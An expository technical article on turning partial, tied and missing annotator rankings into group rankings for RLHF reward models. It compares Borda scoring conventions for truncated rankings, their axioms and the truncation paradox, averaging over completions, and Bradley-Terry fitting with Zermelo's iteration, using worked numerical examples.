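# Aggregating partial annotator rankings for reward models: Borda scoring and Bradley-Terry fitting

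## How annotators' judgements become a group ranking

A reward model learns from human preferences to give a numerical score to a response, which is one candidate answer to a prompt. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers need the reward model because nobody can write a formula for what people want from an answer. But people can tell a good answer from a bad one, which Lambert notes is far easier than writing a good one.

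Annotators often disagree, and each sees only a small part of the material. A procedure must turn their incomplete opinions into a group ranking, which is a single order or set of scores for the responses to one prompt. Borda scoring, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, gives each response points for its position in each annotator's ranking and adds them up, and the response with the highest total comes first. The Bradley-Terry model instead gives each response a score and makes the chance that one response beats another depend on the difference between their scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The choice of procedure matters because different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, as the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* shows.

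### What annotators supply

Most often an annotator compares two responses side by side and chooses the better one, usually on a graded scale. Lambert gives a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so that the annotator has to choose one response. Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work on Claude but, like others, trained only on which response the annotator preferred.

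Which response an annotator prefers can be an unreliable signal without a measure of how strong the preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants rejudged the same pairs of responses after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgements were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. The sample is small, but some apparent disagreement between annotators is probably due to individual annotators' inconsistency.

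An annotator can also order a whole slate, the set of responses that one annotator sees together. A partial ranking orders only some of the responses under consideration. If the annotator saw every response but ordered only the best few, the ranking is top-truncated. The shortest top-truncated ranking names a single favourite. For example, *IndoPref* (2025), a dataset of Indonesian preferences, includes judgements in which annotators read five responses to a prompt and picked the one they liked best overall. Each pick determines the preference in four of the ten possible pairs.

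Ties are common. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26.32 percent of the annotations in MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements of every pair, are ties after overlong texts are removed. Its experiments ignore ties in both training and testing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, mention the alternative of counting a tie as half a win for each side. Annotators may also reject the comparison. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, offered them the option "Neither response is valid" and removed every pair for which at least one annotator chose it.

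Developers also collect ratings of single responses, on a scale of one to five or through a thumbs-up button, but Lambert describes training on comparisons as the common practice. Ratings distinguish poorly between similar responses. In preliminary experiments for *TaP* (2025), which uses language models as judges, responses scored one at a time often received identical scores.

### How entries go missing

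Take an invented case with one prompt, four responses and four annotators.

| Annotator | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | 4th |
| 2 | 1st | not shown | 2nd | 3rd |
| 3 | 1st | unranked | 2nd | unranked |
| 4 | skipped | skipped | skipped | skipped |

Annotator 1 ordered all six pairs. Annotator 2 never saw B and ordered three. Annotator 3 saw all four responses but ranked only the best two, A and C. This orders every pair except B and D, five in total. Annotator 4 opened the task and skipped it. Coverage, meaning how often each pair of responses is compared, is therefore uneven. Three annotators compared A with C, but only one compared B with D.

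Annotators 2 and 3 both leave a blank under B. Annotator 2's blank means no opinion, while annotator 3's means that B is worse than A and C. If a dataset stores only the ranks and not what each person saw, the two blanks can't be told apart.

Statisticians sort missing entries by the reason for their absence:

- Entries are *missing completely at random* when their absence has nothing to do with the annotators' preferences, as when software deals out responses by lot.
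- They are *missing at random* when absence depends only on things recorded in the data, as when fewer people see the long responses and the dataset records length.
- They are *missing not at random* when absence depends on the unseen preference itself, as when annotators omit what they dislike.

Annotator 3's blanks are of the last kind. Annotator 4's could be any of the three, since the table does not record why he skipped. He may have run out of time or found all four responses bad.

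Researchers also create missing judgements when they clean the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Those removals may have little to do with preference, but dropping ties removes the comparisons in which the annotator saw no difference.

### Merging before training, or pooling

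Developers can merge the annotators' rankings for each prompt before training, so that the model learns from one group ranking per prompt. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, did this with an AI judge instead of people. GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, in a new random order each time. Devine summed the Borda scores over the five rankings and used the top and bottom responses as the good and bad examples for training a language model directly, without a reward model. Only 8.4 percent of the top responses had ranked first all five times. In five of six languages, a model trained on only the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings matched or beat the one trained on all the prompts.

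The alternative is to pool the comparisons from every annotator and prompt, and combine them by fitting the reward model to the whole set. Where two annotators contradict each other, the fit uses both judgements and produces scores that are a compromise between them. Halpern and colleagues argue that this makes reward modelling a form of voting, although practitioners usually describe it as estimation. Pooling treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth, when the conflicts may be real differences in values.

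When each pair has only one judge, there are no judgements to merge beforehand, so pooling is the only option. Devine quotes the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, as saying that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor because of cost. The *ResponseRank* experiments imitate this situation by drawing only one of MultiPref's four annotations for each training pair.

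Merging and pooling give different results when annotators disagree. Suppose two annotators prefer A to B and a third prefers B to A. Merging produces "A above B", the same result as a unanimous vote. Pooling keeps all three judgements, so a reward model flexible enough to fit them would give A a smaller lead than after a unanimous vote. Merging therefore suits a developer who thinks the third annotator made a mistake, but it is harder to defend if that annotator wants something different from an assistant than the other two do.

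Some developers replace the judgements on each pair with the majority's choice and then pool the results. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems work this way, and that in the idealised case this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

### Ranked pairs in OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant, is an early public example of merging rankings. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. In the ranking task, a volunteer saw two or more replies to the same message and dragged them into order, or marked all of them as factually incorrect. The project's settings called for three rankings of each reply.

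To merge the rankings the team used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule it credits to a 1987 paper by T. N. Tideman. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of replies, count how many annotators put one above the other. The reply with more votes wins the pair.
2. Sort the winning pairs from the strongest to the weakest.
3. Go down the list and draw an arrow from each winner to its loser, leaving out any arrow that would close a circle.
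4. Put the reply with no arrow pointing at it first in the group ranking, delete it together with its arrows, and repeat until no replies remain.

In Kilcher and colleagues' example, two people rank A, B, C and one ranks B, A, C. A beats C three times, B beats C three times and A beats B twice. These pairwise results form no cycle, so all of them are kept and the merged order is A, B, C.

The rule is useful when majorities form a cycle. Suppose three of seven people rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, and two rank C, A, B. Then A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. The rule adds the arrows from A to B and from B to C. It leaves out the arrow from C to A because that would complete the cycle, so the merged order is A, B, C even though four of the seven people prefer C to A.

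OpenAssistant rarely had this much data for a message. If only three people vote and each ranks every reply, a cycle among three replies can arise only when all three pairwise contests end two to one. The margins are then equal, so which arrow is left out depends on the order in which the program happens to process tied pairs. Under the settings listed in the paper, which changed during the project, a message could have at most two replies, and ranked pairs with two replies is the same as a majority vote.

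Missing entries cause a different problem. Step 1 counts votes, so a pair decided 3–2 ranks as stronger than a pair decided 2–0, only because more people compared the first pair.

The team then trained reward models on pairs from the merged rankings. Reinforcement learning with those models improved some benchmark results but not others. Kilcher and colleagues suspected this was partly because their volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while InstructGPT's annotators had ranked the model's own outputs. The results therefore don't really test how well ranked pairs works.

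### Collection practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers now try to avoid that mismatch. Lambert says the working assumption is that annotators should judge responses from the current family of models, though he notes that the evidence for this is not well documented. Companies usually buy the judgements from data vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches. A typical contract lasts about six weeks, and a smaller one costs around $500,000. Developers also gather comparisons inside their products, for example by having ChatGPT users choose the better of two responses.

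Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data. Language models now do some of the judging, and in *TaP* at least five of them judge each pair. According to Lambert, academic studies find AI preference data about as good as human data, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage.

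The largest recent public human datasets that Lambert names are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five people independently judge each pair on a six-point scale with no option for a tie. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and the final dataset has 40,476 pairs. Before training, the team merged the judgements for each pair by keeping the three that agreed best, averaging them and rounding the result. They discarded the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart. Pairs that rounded to zero stayed in the published data, but the team left them out of reward-model training. Agreement between annotators was very high (a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect), but Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering, so the figure does not measure how far people agree about responses in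 general.

Other projects have many more people rate each item. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are, 25 people rated each response, with 15 responses for each of 50 prompts, for a total of 18,750 ratings. The researchers also collected pairwise preferences.

Complete rankings of the same slate by several people are harder to find. One source is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) built on the same study and kept 986 prompts after cleaning. A table of people against prompts would be about 98 percent empty, since nobody judged more than 20. Participants were asked to rank all four responses to each prompt they judged, so the missing rankings are mostly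 for prompts they didn't judge, and a different set of people determines the group ranking for each prompt.

Hitzig and colleagues then ran a follow-up in which 982 people ranked three responses per prompt for 140 of the prompts. The three were the top response from the first study and two rewritten versions of it. The researchers merged the rankings for each prompt by averaging positions, which gives the same order as Borda scoring when everyone ranks every response. They wanted to test a set of scores based on criteria that participants in the first study had written or rated. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60 percent of the time, but matched the merged ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. Averaging had removed much of the variation between individuals, and it's impossible to tell from the rankings alone how much of that variation was noise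 and how much was real disagreement.

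## Borda scoring when some responses are left unranked

Hitzig and colleagues could average positions because their participants ranked every response. When annotators stop partway, a developer has to decide how many points an unranked response gets, and that decision alone can change which response comes first.

### Complete rankings

*The Borda Class*, by Terzopoulou and Endriss, studies how the Borda rule extends to top-truncated rankings and credits Jean-Charles de Borda with introducing the rule in 1784. When an annotator ranks all m responses to a prompt, the response in position j gets m − j points, so first place earns m − 1 and last place earns nothing. A response's Borda score is its total over all annotators.

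A response's Borda score is also the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all annotators. An annotator who ranks a response in position j gives it m − j points and prefers it to the m − j responses below it, so each point corresponds to one win. With n annotators, each response takes part in n(m − 1) comparisons, and dividing its score by that number gives the fraction it wins. For example, if three annotators each rank four responses, a response with 6 points has won 6 of its 9 comparisons.

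### Three conventions for short rankings

Now suppose the annotator saw all m responses but ranked only the best k. Each of the k beats each unranked response, but the order among the m − k unranked ones is unknown. Three conventions are common:

| Convention | Points for the response in position j | Points for each unranked response | Drop from the last ranked response to the unranked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
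| Zero for unranked | m − j | 0 | m − k |
| Shared leftovers | m − j | (m − k − 1)/2 | (m − k + 1)/2 |
| Scaling to length | k − j + 1 | 0 | 1 |

The leftovers in the second row are the points for the empty places, which run from m − k − 1 down to 0 and average (m − k − 1)/2. Neighbouring ranked responses are always one point apart, so the conventions differ only in the size of the drop in the last column. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (Zhou, Wang and Guo, 2024) gives the example of a voter who ranks three of five candidates. The ranked three get 4, 3 and 2 points under the first two conventions and 3, 2 and 1 under scaling. The unranked two get half a point each with shared leftovers and zero under the other two conventions.

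The term "modified Borda count" refers to different scoring rules in different papers. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (Narodytska and Walsh) uses it for scaling points to the length of the ranking, the method the Irish Green Party uses to elect its chair. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang, 2020) uses it for giving unranked candidates zero points.

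Terzopoulou and Endriss call giving unranked responses zero "pessimistic" Borda and sharing the leftover points among them "averaged" Borda. Their third rule, "optimistic" Borda, keeps m − j for the ranked responses and gives each unranked one m − k − 1, the points for the next free place. Subtracting m − k − 1 from every response's score in that annotator's ranking leaves k − j + 1 for the ranked responses and zero for the rest, the same scores as scaling. Endriss and Fioravanti (2024), in *Voting with Partial Orders*, call such a change an additive shift. It changes all the totals by the same amount, so optimistic Borda and scaling produce the same group ranking.

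An example with seven annotators and four responses shows how much the convention can matter. Four annotators rank only X. The other three rank all four in the order Y, Z, W, X.

| Convention | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for unranked | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Shared leftovers | 12 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Scaling to length | 7 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

If unranked responses get zero points, X gets 3 points from each of its four supporters and wins 12 to 9. If the unranked responses share the leftover points instead, Y gains one point from each of those four annotators and overtakes X. If points are scaled to the number of responses ranked, a ranking that names only X gives it 1 point, while a complete ranking gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. X then gets 4 points in total from its supporters and 3 from the other annotators.

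The result depends on where X's four supporters would have placed Y, which they did not record. If all four had put Y last, complete rankings would have given Y 9 points to X's 12. If all four had put Y second, Y would have had 17. Zero for unranked gives the same margin between X and Y as the first case, scaling gives the same margin as the second, and shared leftovers gives a margin halfway between. Neither case can hold for Y, Z and W together, because each annotator can put only one response second and one last. Shared leftovers avoids this inconsistency because the points from a short ranking still total 6, as they do for a complete one.

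Another option is to count only the pairs in which an annotator ranked both responses. The four rankings that list only X contain no such pair, so they add no points, and Y beats X by 9 points to 0. Those four annotators saw all four responses, so this method discards twelve pairwise preferences for X. It would be reasonable if they had seen only X.

The conventions can disagree with fewer than seven annotators. Terzopoulou and Endriss give a case with three voters and four alternatives, in which one voter ranks A above B and stops, another names only B, and the third ranks C, D, A, B. B wins if unranked alternatives get zero, A and B tie under shared leftovers, and A and C tie under scaling. Groups this small occur in practice, as in OpenAssistant. However, if every annotator names only a single favourite from the same set of responses, all three conventions order the responses by how many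 annotators chose them.

### Pairwise wins and win rates

Terzopoulou and Endriss show that each convention corresponds to a way of counting pairwise wins and losses. Counting only a response's wins gives the zero-for-unranked scores. Ranking responses from fewest losses to most gives the same order as scaling to length. Ranking them by wins minus losses gives the same order as shared leftovers, and so does counting wins plus half a win for each response in a pair that an annotator leaves unordered.

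Pairwise counting also works for partial rankings that have no clear top and bottom. Endriss and Fioravanti describe an app user who prefers Instagram to Facebook and Facebook to TikTok, prefers Gmail to Yahoo, and can't compare Uber with anything. If we count only wins, Uber scores zero, the same as TikTok and Yahoo, even though the user ranked nothing above it. If we subtract losses from wins, Uber still scores zero, but TikTok drops to −2 and Yahoo to −1. Subtracting losses is therefore safer when a blank means "no opinion".

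Many preference datasets contain separate pairwise comparisons instead of rankings. For these datasets, the Borda score becomes a win rate, which has two versions. W(i, j) is the number of times annotators preferred response i to response j, and N(i, j) is the number of times they compared the two.

- The *pooled win rate* of i is its total wins divided by its total comparisons: the sum of W(i, j) over all opponents j, divided by the sum of N(i, j).
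- The *opponent-averaged win rate* of i is the average of W(i, j)/N(i, j) over its m − 1 opponents, each with equal weight.

When every annotator judges every pair, both equal the Borda score divided by n(m − 1). They differ when coverage is uneven. Suppose annotators compare P with R 90 times and P wins 81. They compare Q with R ten times and Q wins nine. They compare P with Q ten times and Q wins six.

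| Response | Pooled win rate | Opponent-averaged win rate |
|---|---|---|
| P | 85/100 = 0.85 | (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65 |
| Q | 15/20 = 0.75 | (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75 |
| R | 10/100 = 0.10 | (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.10 |

P and Q do equally well against R, and Q beats P in direct comparisons. The pooled rate still ranks P first because P was compared with the weak response R far more often. Averaging by opponent removes that advantage, but the average is undefined if a pair has no comparisons, and a pair with one comparison counts as much as a pair with 90. If annotators had compared P with Q only once and chosen P, P's average would have risen to 0.95 and Q's would have fallen to 0.45.

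### The axioms behind each convention

Voting theorists compare rules by their axioms, which are properties that a rule must have for every possible set of rankings. Four of them are basic here:

- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which annotator gave which ranking.
- *Neutrality*: renaming the responses renames the winners and changes nothing else.
- *Reinforcement*: if two groups of annotators have any winners in common, those are exactly the winners when the groups combine.
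- *Continuity*: enough copies of one group's rankings will outweigh any other group.

When data arrives in batches, reinforcement means that if two batches of annotators agree on the best response, combining the batches should not change it. The Copeland rule can violate reinforcement. Terzopoulou and Endriss give three voters whose rankings produce a tie between A, B and C under a Copeland-style rule. When they add a fourth voter who ranks A first, reinforcement requires A to win alone, but A and B tie.

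H. P. Young proved in the 1970s that, for complete rankings, the rules with all four properties are the scoring rules, which award points by position and add them up. Ayadi and colleagues extend this result to rankings of exactly k candidates per voter. Their proof takes a rule with the four properties and applies it to complete rankings by ignoring everything below position k. By Young's theorem, the resulting rule is a scoring rule, and it must give every position below k the same number of points because it ignores their order. Terzopoulou and Endriss cover rankings of varying length by adapting a result from Kruger and Terzopoulou's *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences*.

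These axioms do not specify how many points each position should carry. Terzopoulou and Endriss define the Borda class as the scoring rules that give ranked responses m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to m − k points, and give every unranked response the same smaller number, which may depend on k. They prove that the rules in this class are exactly those that satisfy the basic four axioms and two further ones.

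The first is monotonicity. If a winning response swaps places with a response that an annotator ranked above it, the winning response must become the only winner. Higher positions must therefore earn more points.

The other, top-cancellation, applies when all annotators place the same set of responses above everything else. If the annotators split evenly on every pair within that set, then either the whole set wins or none of it does. This leads to Borda's equal steps. Suppose one annotator ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, with any other responses below. Each pair splits one to one, so the three must tie. A and C each have a first and a third place, while B has two second places, so second place must be worth halfway between first and third.

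All that remains is the number of points for unranked responses, and Terzopoulou and Endriss find a distinguishing axiom for each convention.

Giving unranked responses zero points is the only rule in the class under which an unranked response's points don't depend on how many others are unranked. Under the matching axiom, *bot-indifference*, if an annotator adds one more response to the end of a ranking and that response doesn't win, the change must not affect whether any response that is still unranked wins.

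The optimistic form of scaling is the only rule in the class that gives a response the same points whether an annotator ranks it last or leaves it unranked. Adding a response to the end of a ranking therefore can't stop any response the annotator had already ranked from winning. The matching axiom, *dom-power*, is based on the idea that one winner should break a tie with another only by gaining support against it.

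Shared leftovers is the only rule in the class with *full-cancellation*, which requires all responses to tie whenever annotators split evenly on every pair. In an example with four annotators and three responses, two annotators rank only A, one ranks B > C > A, and one ranks C > B > A. The annotators split two to two on A against B and on A against C, and one to one on B against C. Shared leftovers gives each response 4 points. Zero for unranked gives A 4 points and B and C 3 each, so A wins. Scaling gives A 4 points and B and C 5 each, so A loses. Even though the annotators are evenly split on every pair, zero for unranked favours the response whose supporters stopped early, and scaling penalises it. Full-cancellation is a demanding axiom because, together with neutrality, reinforcement and monotonicity, it implies everything else that defines the class.

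Giving unranked responses zero points can even make a response win when it would lose to every other by majority vote. In an example from Terzopoulou and Endriss, four of nine voters rank only A. The other five rank A last and split their points evenly among the other three alternatives. A loses each pairwise contest by five to four, yet it gets 12 points and the others get 10 each. If the first four voters' leftover points were shared equally among the alternatives they left unranked, A would still get 12, but the others would get 14 each.

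That is a strong argument against zero for unranked, but the other conventions don't always follow majorities either. In the seven-annotator example, X beats each other response by four to three, but both shared leftovers and scaling put Y first. Borda scoring can also go against the majority when rankings are complete, because it counts how far apart two responses are ranked as well as which is ahead. A developer who wants the majority's choice to win needs a different rule, such as ranked pairs.

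### The incentive to stop early

A voting rule suffers from the *truncation paradox* if some voters can get a result they prefer by submitting only the first part of their true ranking. Suppose X's four supporters rank the responses X, Y, Z, W. If they submit this full ranking, Y beats X by 17 points to 12. If they list only X and the developer gives unranked responses zero points, X wins by 12 to 9. Narodytska and Walsh show that under this convention the best tactical ranking always consists of the favourite alone. They also quote an account that the French Academy gave up Borda's rule because voters had learned to manipulate it by shortening their lists.

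When unranked responses share the leftover points, whether stopping early helps X depends on where X's supporters would otherwise have ranked its strongest rival, Y. If they would have put Y second, stopping early lowers Y's score from 17 to 13, but Y still wins. If they would have put Y last, stopping early raises Y's score from 9 to 13, and Y wins instead of X.

Scaling points to the number of responses ranked removes the incentive to stop early. Suppose one response is in position j of the annotator's true ranking and another is below it, in position p. In a complete ranking, the first leads by p − j points. If the annotator stops after k responses, ranking the first but not the second, the lead is k − j + 1. Since p is at least k + 1, this is never more than p − j, so stopping early can shrink a preferred response's lead but can't increase it.

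*Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox* reaches the same conclusion for a broader family of rules. In one-round scoring elections, the paradox cannot occur under the optimistic way of counting unranked candidates or under the modified Borda count. In a 2020 working paper, Kamwa calculated that the paradox is more likely when unranked candidates get zero points than when they share the leftover points. The calculation assumes that every possible split of the voters among the rankings is equally likely. Real annotators agree more than this assumption implies, so the comparison between the conventions is more useful than the probabilities themselves.

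Narodytska and Walsh prove that under scaling or shared leftovers, it is NP-hard to determine whether two voters can vote tactically to make their favourite win, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly when there are many candidates. The problem is just as hard with complete rankings. It is trivial when unranked candidates score zero, because the two voters can simply rank only their favourite.

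Most paid annotators probably have no stake in which response wins, but people also shorten rankings for reasons other than tactics. At the 1992 Irish general election, only 8.3 percent of voters in Dublin North ranked all twelve candidates, and the median voter ranked four. Ireland uses the single transferable vote, which passes a ballot to the voter's next choice when a candidate is eliminated. Narodytska and Walsh prove that shortening a ballot gives no tactical advantage under that system, so these voters presumably stopped because they had no further preferences or didn't want to keep ranking.

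This weakens the case for scaling as a way of ranking responses. Scaling would encourage the few annotators who vote tactically to rank more responses, but it would also reduce the influence of everyone who stopped out of fatigue. In the seven-annotator example, an annotator who names only X puts it one point ahead of each rival, while one who ranks everything puts Y three points ahead of X.

### Averaging over possible completions

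The three conventions are designed for annotators who saw every response. If an annotator never saw a response, there is no reason to place it below the ones she ranked. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem in benchmarks, where each task has a ranking of only the language systems tested on it. The paper's method considers every complete ranking that keeps the observed order and weights them all equally.

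The method has three steps:

1. For each partial ranking and each pair of systems, find the share of completions in which one stands above the other.
2. Add these shares over all the partial rankings.
3. Give each system the sum of its shares against all its opponents, which is its average Borda score over the completions.

If the partial ranking contains both systems, the share is 1 or 0. If it contains neither, the share is one half. The remaining case is an absent system against one in position j of the k observed. The observed systems leave k + 1 gaps: one above the first, one below the last, and one between each pair of neighbours. The absent system is equally likely to fall into any of them, and j of the gaps lie above position j. It therefore stands above that system in

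j/(k + 1)

of the completions. Himmi and colleagues derive the share from a much longer sum, whose printed form contains an error: it adds two factorials where it should multiply them. The gap argument avoids the sum.

With m responses in all, the observed response in position j then scores

(k − j) + (m − k)(k + 1 − j)/(k + 1),

where the first part counts its wins over observed responses and the second its expected wins over absent ones. Every absent response gets (m − 1)/2, the exact middle of the scale.

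Annotator 2 in the earlier table ranked A, C, D and never saw B. Averaging over the four possible completions gives A 2.75 points, B 1.5, C 1.5 and D 0.25. Scoring unranked responses as zero would have placed B below D, even though the annotator might have liked B much more. An annotator who sees only one response gives all four 1.5 points, which has no effect on the group ranking.

Averaging over completions can also split the leftover points equally among the unranked responses. If the annotator saw every response and ranked the best k, the only valid completions keep the unranked responses at the bottom. Each unranked response is then equally likely to take any of the last m − k places, so its average score is (m − k − 1)/2. The same list of ranks can therefore produce different scores depending on which responses the annotator saw.

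Himmi and colleagues tested their method on four collections of benchmark results, the largest of which, GLUE, had 105 systems and nine tasks. They deleted scores at random and measured how closely the new ranking matched the one from the full data, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They compared their method with the usual practice of averaging each system's remaining raw scores. When between 5 and 40 percent of the scores were missing, the match was more than 10 points better with completions than with averaging. The two methods also produced very different rankings from the same incomplete data, with an average tau between them of only 0.17 on GLUE and no higher than 0.36 on any of the four collections.

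One of their examples, from the XTREME benchmark, has ten systems and four groups of tasks, with 18 of the 40 scores missing. One system had a single score, 92.6 in sentence retrieval, where most systems scored above 90. The raw average of the available scores put it first. Another system scored best in all three groups for which it had results, but one of those was question answering, where no system scored above 77. The raw average put this system third, while averaging over completions put it first. With the raw average, as with the pooled win rate, a system can gain by missing the hard tasks.

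Some of the improvement probably comes from using ranks instead of raw averages. In a simulation, Himmi and colleagues multiplied the scores on one task by a constant. This leaves the order of the systems on that task unchanged, so it had no effect on their method, but it increasingly distorted the raw averages. A comparison with another rank-based method would have separated the benefit of ranks from the benefit of completions. The random deletions also suit the assumption that every completion is equally likely. If annotators tended to skip responses they disliked, that assumption would score the missing responses too highly.

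## Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to incomplete comparisons

A pooled win rate is inflated when a response meets weak opponents, and an opponent-averaged win rate needs data on every pair. The Bradley-Terry model addresses both problems by estimating each opponent's strength and adjusting for it when scoring a response. However, it assumes that a single score per response can explain all the comparisons.

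### The model and its likelihood

Give each response i a score s(i), and call g(i) = e^s(i) its strength. The model sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(s(j) − s(i))) = g(i)/(g(i) + g(j)).

A response with twice another's strength beats it in two comparisons out of three. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Software therefore usually fixes the average score at zero. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022).

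W(i, j) again counts i's wins over j, and N(i, j) the comparisons between them. If the comparisons are independent, the log-likelihood, meaning the logarithm of the probability of the observed choices, is

ℓ = Σ W(i, j) · log P(i beats j),

where the sum runs over both orders of every pair. The fit maximises ℓ. If s(i) rises slightly, each win of i over j raises ℓ at the rate 1 − P(i beats j), and each loss lowers it at the rate P(i beats j). Adding these up gives the gradient:

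∂ℓ/∂s(i) = Σ [W(i, j) − N(i, j) · P(i beats j)], summed over opponents j.

The first term is the number of wins for response i, and the second is the expected number under the model, given the comparisons i took part in. The derivative is zero at the maximum, so the best scores make these two numbers equal for every response. Easy opponents raise the expected number of wins, so a response that faces them needs more wins to get the same score.

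A pair that nobody compared has W = N = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The model still orders the two responses if they have opponents in common, because odds multiply. If A has twice the strength of B and B has twice the strength of C, then A should beat C four times out of five.

### A chain of four responses

Suppose the true strengths of A, B, C and D are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Annotators compare A with B 90 times, and A wins 60. They compare B with C 9 times, and B wins 6. They compare C with D 90 times, and C wins 60. They compare no other pairs. These counts exactly match the win rates expected from these strengths, so any error comes from the scoring method, not chance.

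| Response | Wins/comparisons | Pooled win rate | Opponent-averaged win rate | Bradley-Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60/90 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 8 |
| B | 36/99 | 0.364 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | 63/99 | 0.636 | 0.5 | 2 |
| D | 30/90 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

The pooled win rate puts C far above B, although B is twice as strong and won their direct comparisons. Most of B's comparisons were against A, the strongest response, and most of C's were against D, the weakest. Averaging each response's win rates against its separate opponents gives B and C a tie, since each was compared with one stronger and one weaker response.

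The Bradley-Terry fit recovers the true strengths. The model predicts that B wins a third of its 90 comparisons with A and two thirds of its 9 with C, for a total of 30 + 6 = 36, which matches B's actual wins. Predicted and actual wins also match for the other three responses. The fit also predicts that A would beat D eight times out of nine, although no annotator compared them. If annotators had compared all six pairs equally often, the opponent-averaged win rates would have been about 0.79, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.21, in the same order as the Bradley-Terry strengths. The fit and Borda scoring always give the same order when every pair is compared equally often.

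### Zermelo's iteration

No formula gives the strengths directly in the general case, but the balance condition can be rearranged into

g(i) = (total wins of i) / Σ [N(i, j)/(g(i) + g(j))].

Zermelo's algorithm uses this equation repeatedly:

1. Start with any positive strengths, for example 1 for every response.
2. Put the current strengths into the right-hand side to get new ones.
3. Rescale them, since only their ratios matter, and repeat until they stop changing.

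*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) classes this iteration as a minorisation-maximisation method. ℓ is awkward to maximise because it subtracts the logarithm of g(i) + g(j), which depends on the strengths of both responses. A logarithm curve never rises above its tangent, so replacing the logarithm with its tangent at the current strengths gives a simpler function that equals ℓ at those strengths and never exceeds it elsewhere. The simpler function has a separate term for each response, and Zermelo's formula gives its maximum. Each round therefore raises ℓ or leaves it unchanged.

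The algorithm converges from any positive starting strengths if a solution exists, but *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that it can be slow. In the chain, if all strengths start at 1, the first round sets each response's strength to twice its pooled win rate, so C begins well ahead of B. When the four strengths update together, B does not overtake C until the fifteenth round. A developer who stopped after ten rounds would report the pooled order as the Bradley-Terry ranking.

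*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* rearranges the same condition differently:

g(i) = Σ [W(i, j) · g(j)/(g(i) + g(j))] / Σ [W(j, i)/(g(i) + g(j))].

This reaches the same solution, over a hundred times faster in some of the paper's cases. On the chain, updating one response at a time from A to D puts B ahead of C in the fourth round. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites later work showing that updating the strengths one at a time is essential to the speed, and that updating them all at once can make this version diverge.

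Reward models learn by gradient descent, which moves the scores a small step along the gradient at each iteration. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2019) show in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* that gradient descent converges at the same rate as Zermelo's algorithm, up to a constant factor. Both converge more slowly when few comparisons connect some groups of items to the rest.

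### When a finite solution exists

L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that a finite, unique solution exists exactly when, for every division of the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a graph with an arrow from response i to response j if i has beaten j at least once. This graph must be strongly connected, meaning that one can follow arrows from any response to any other.

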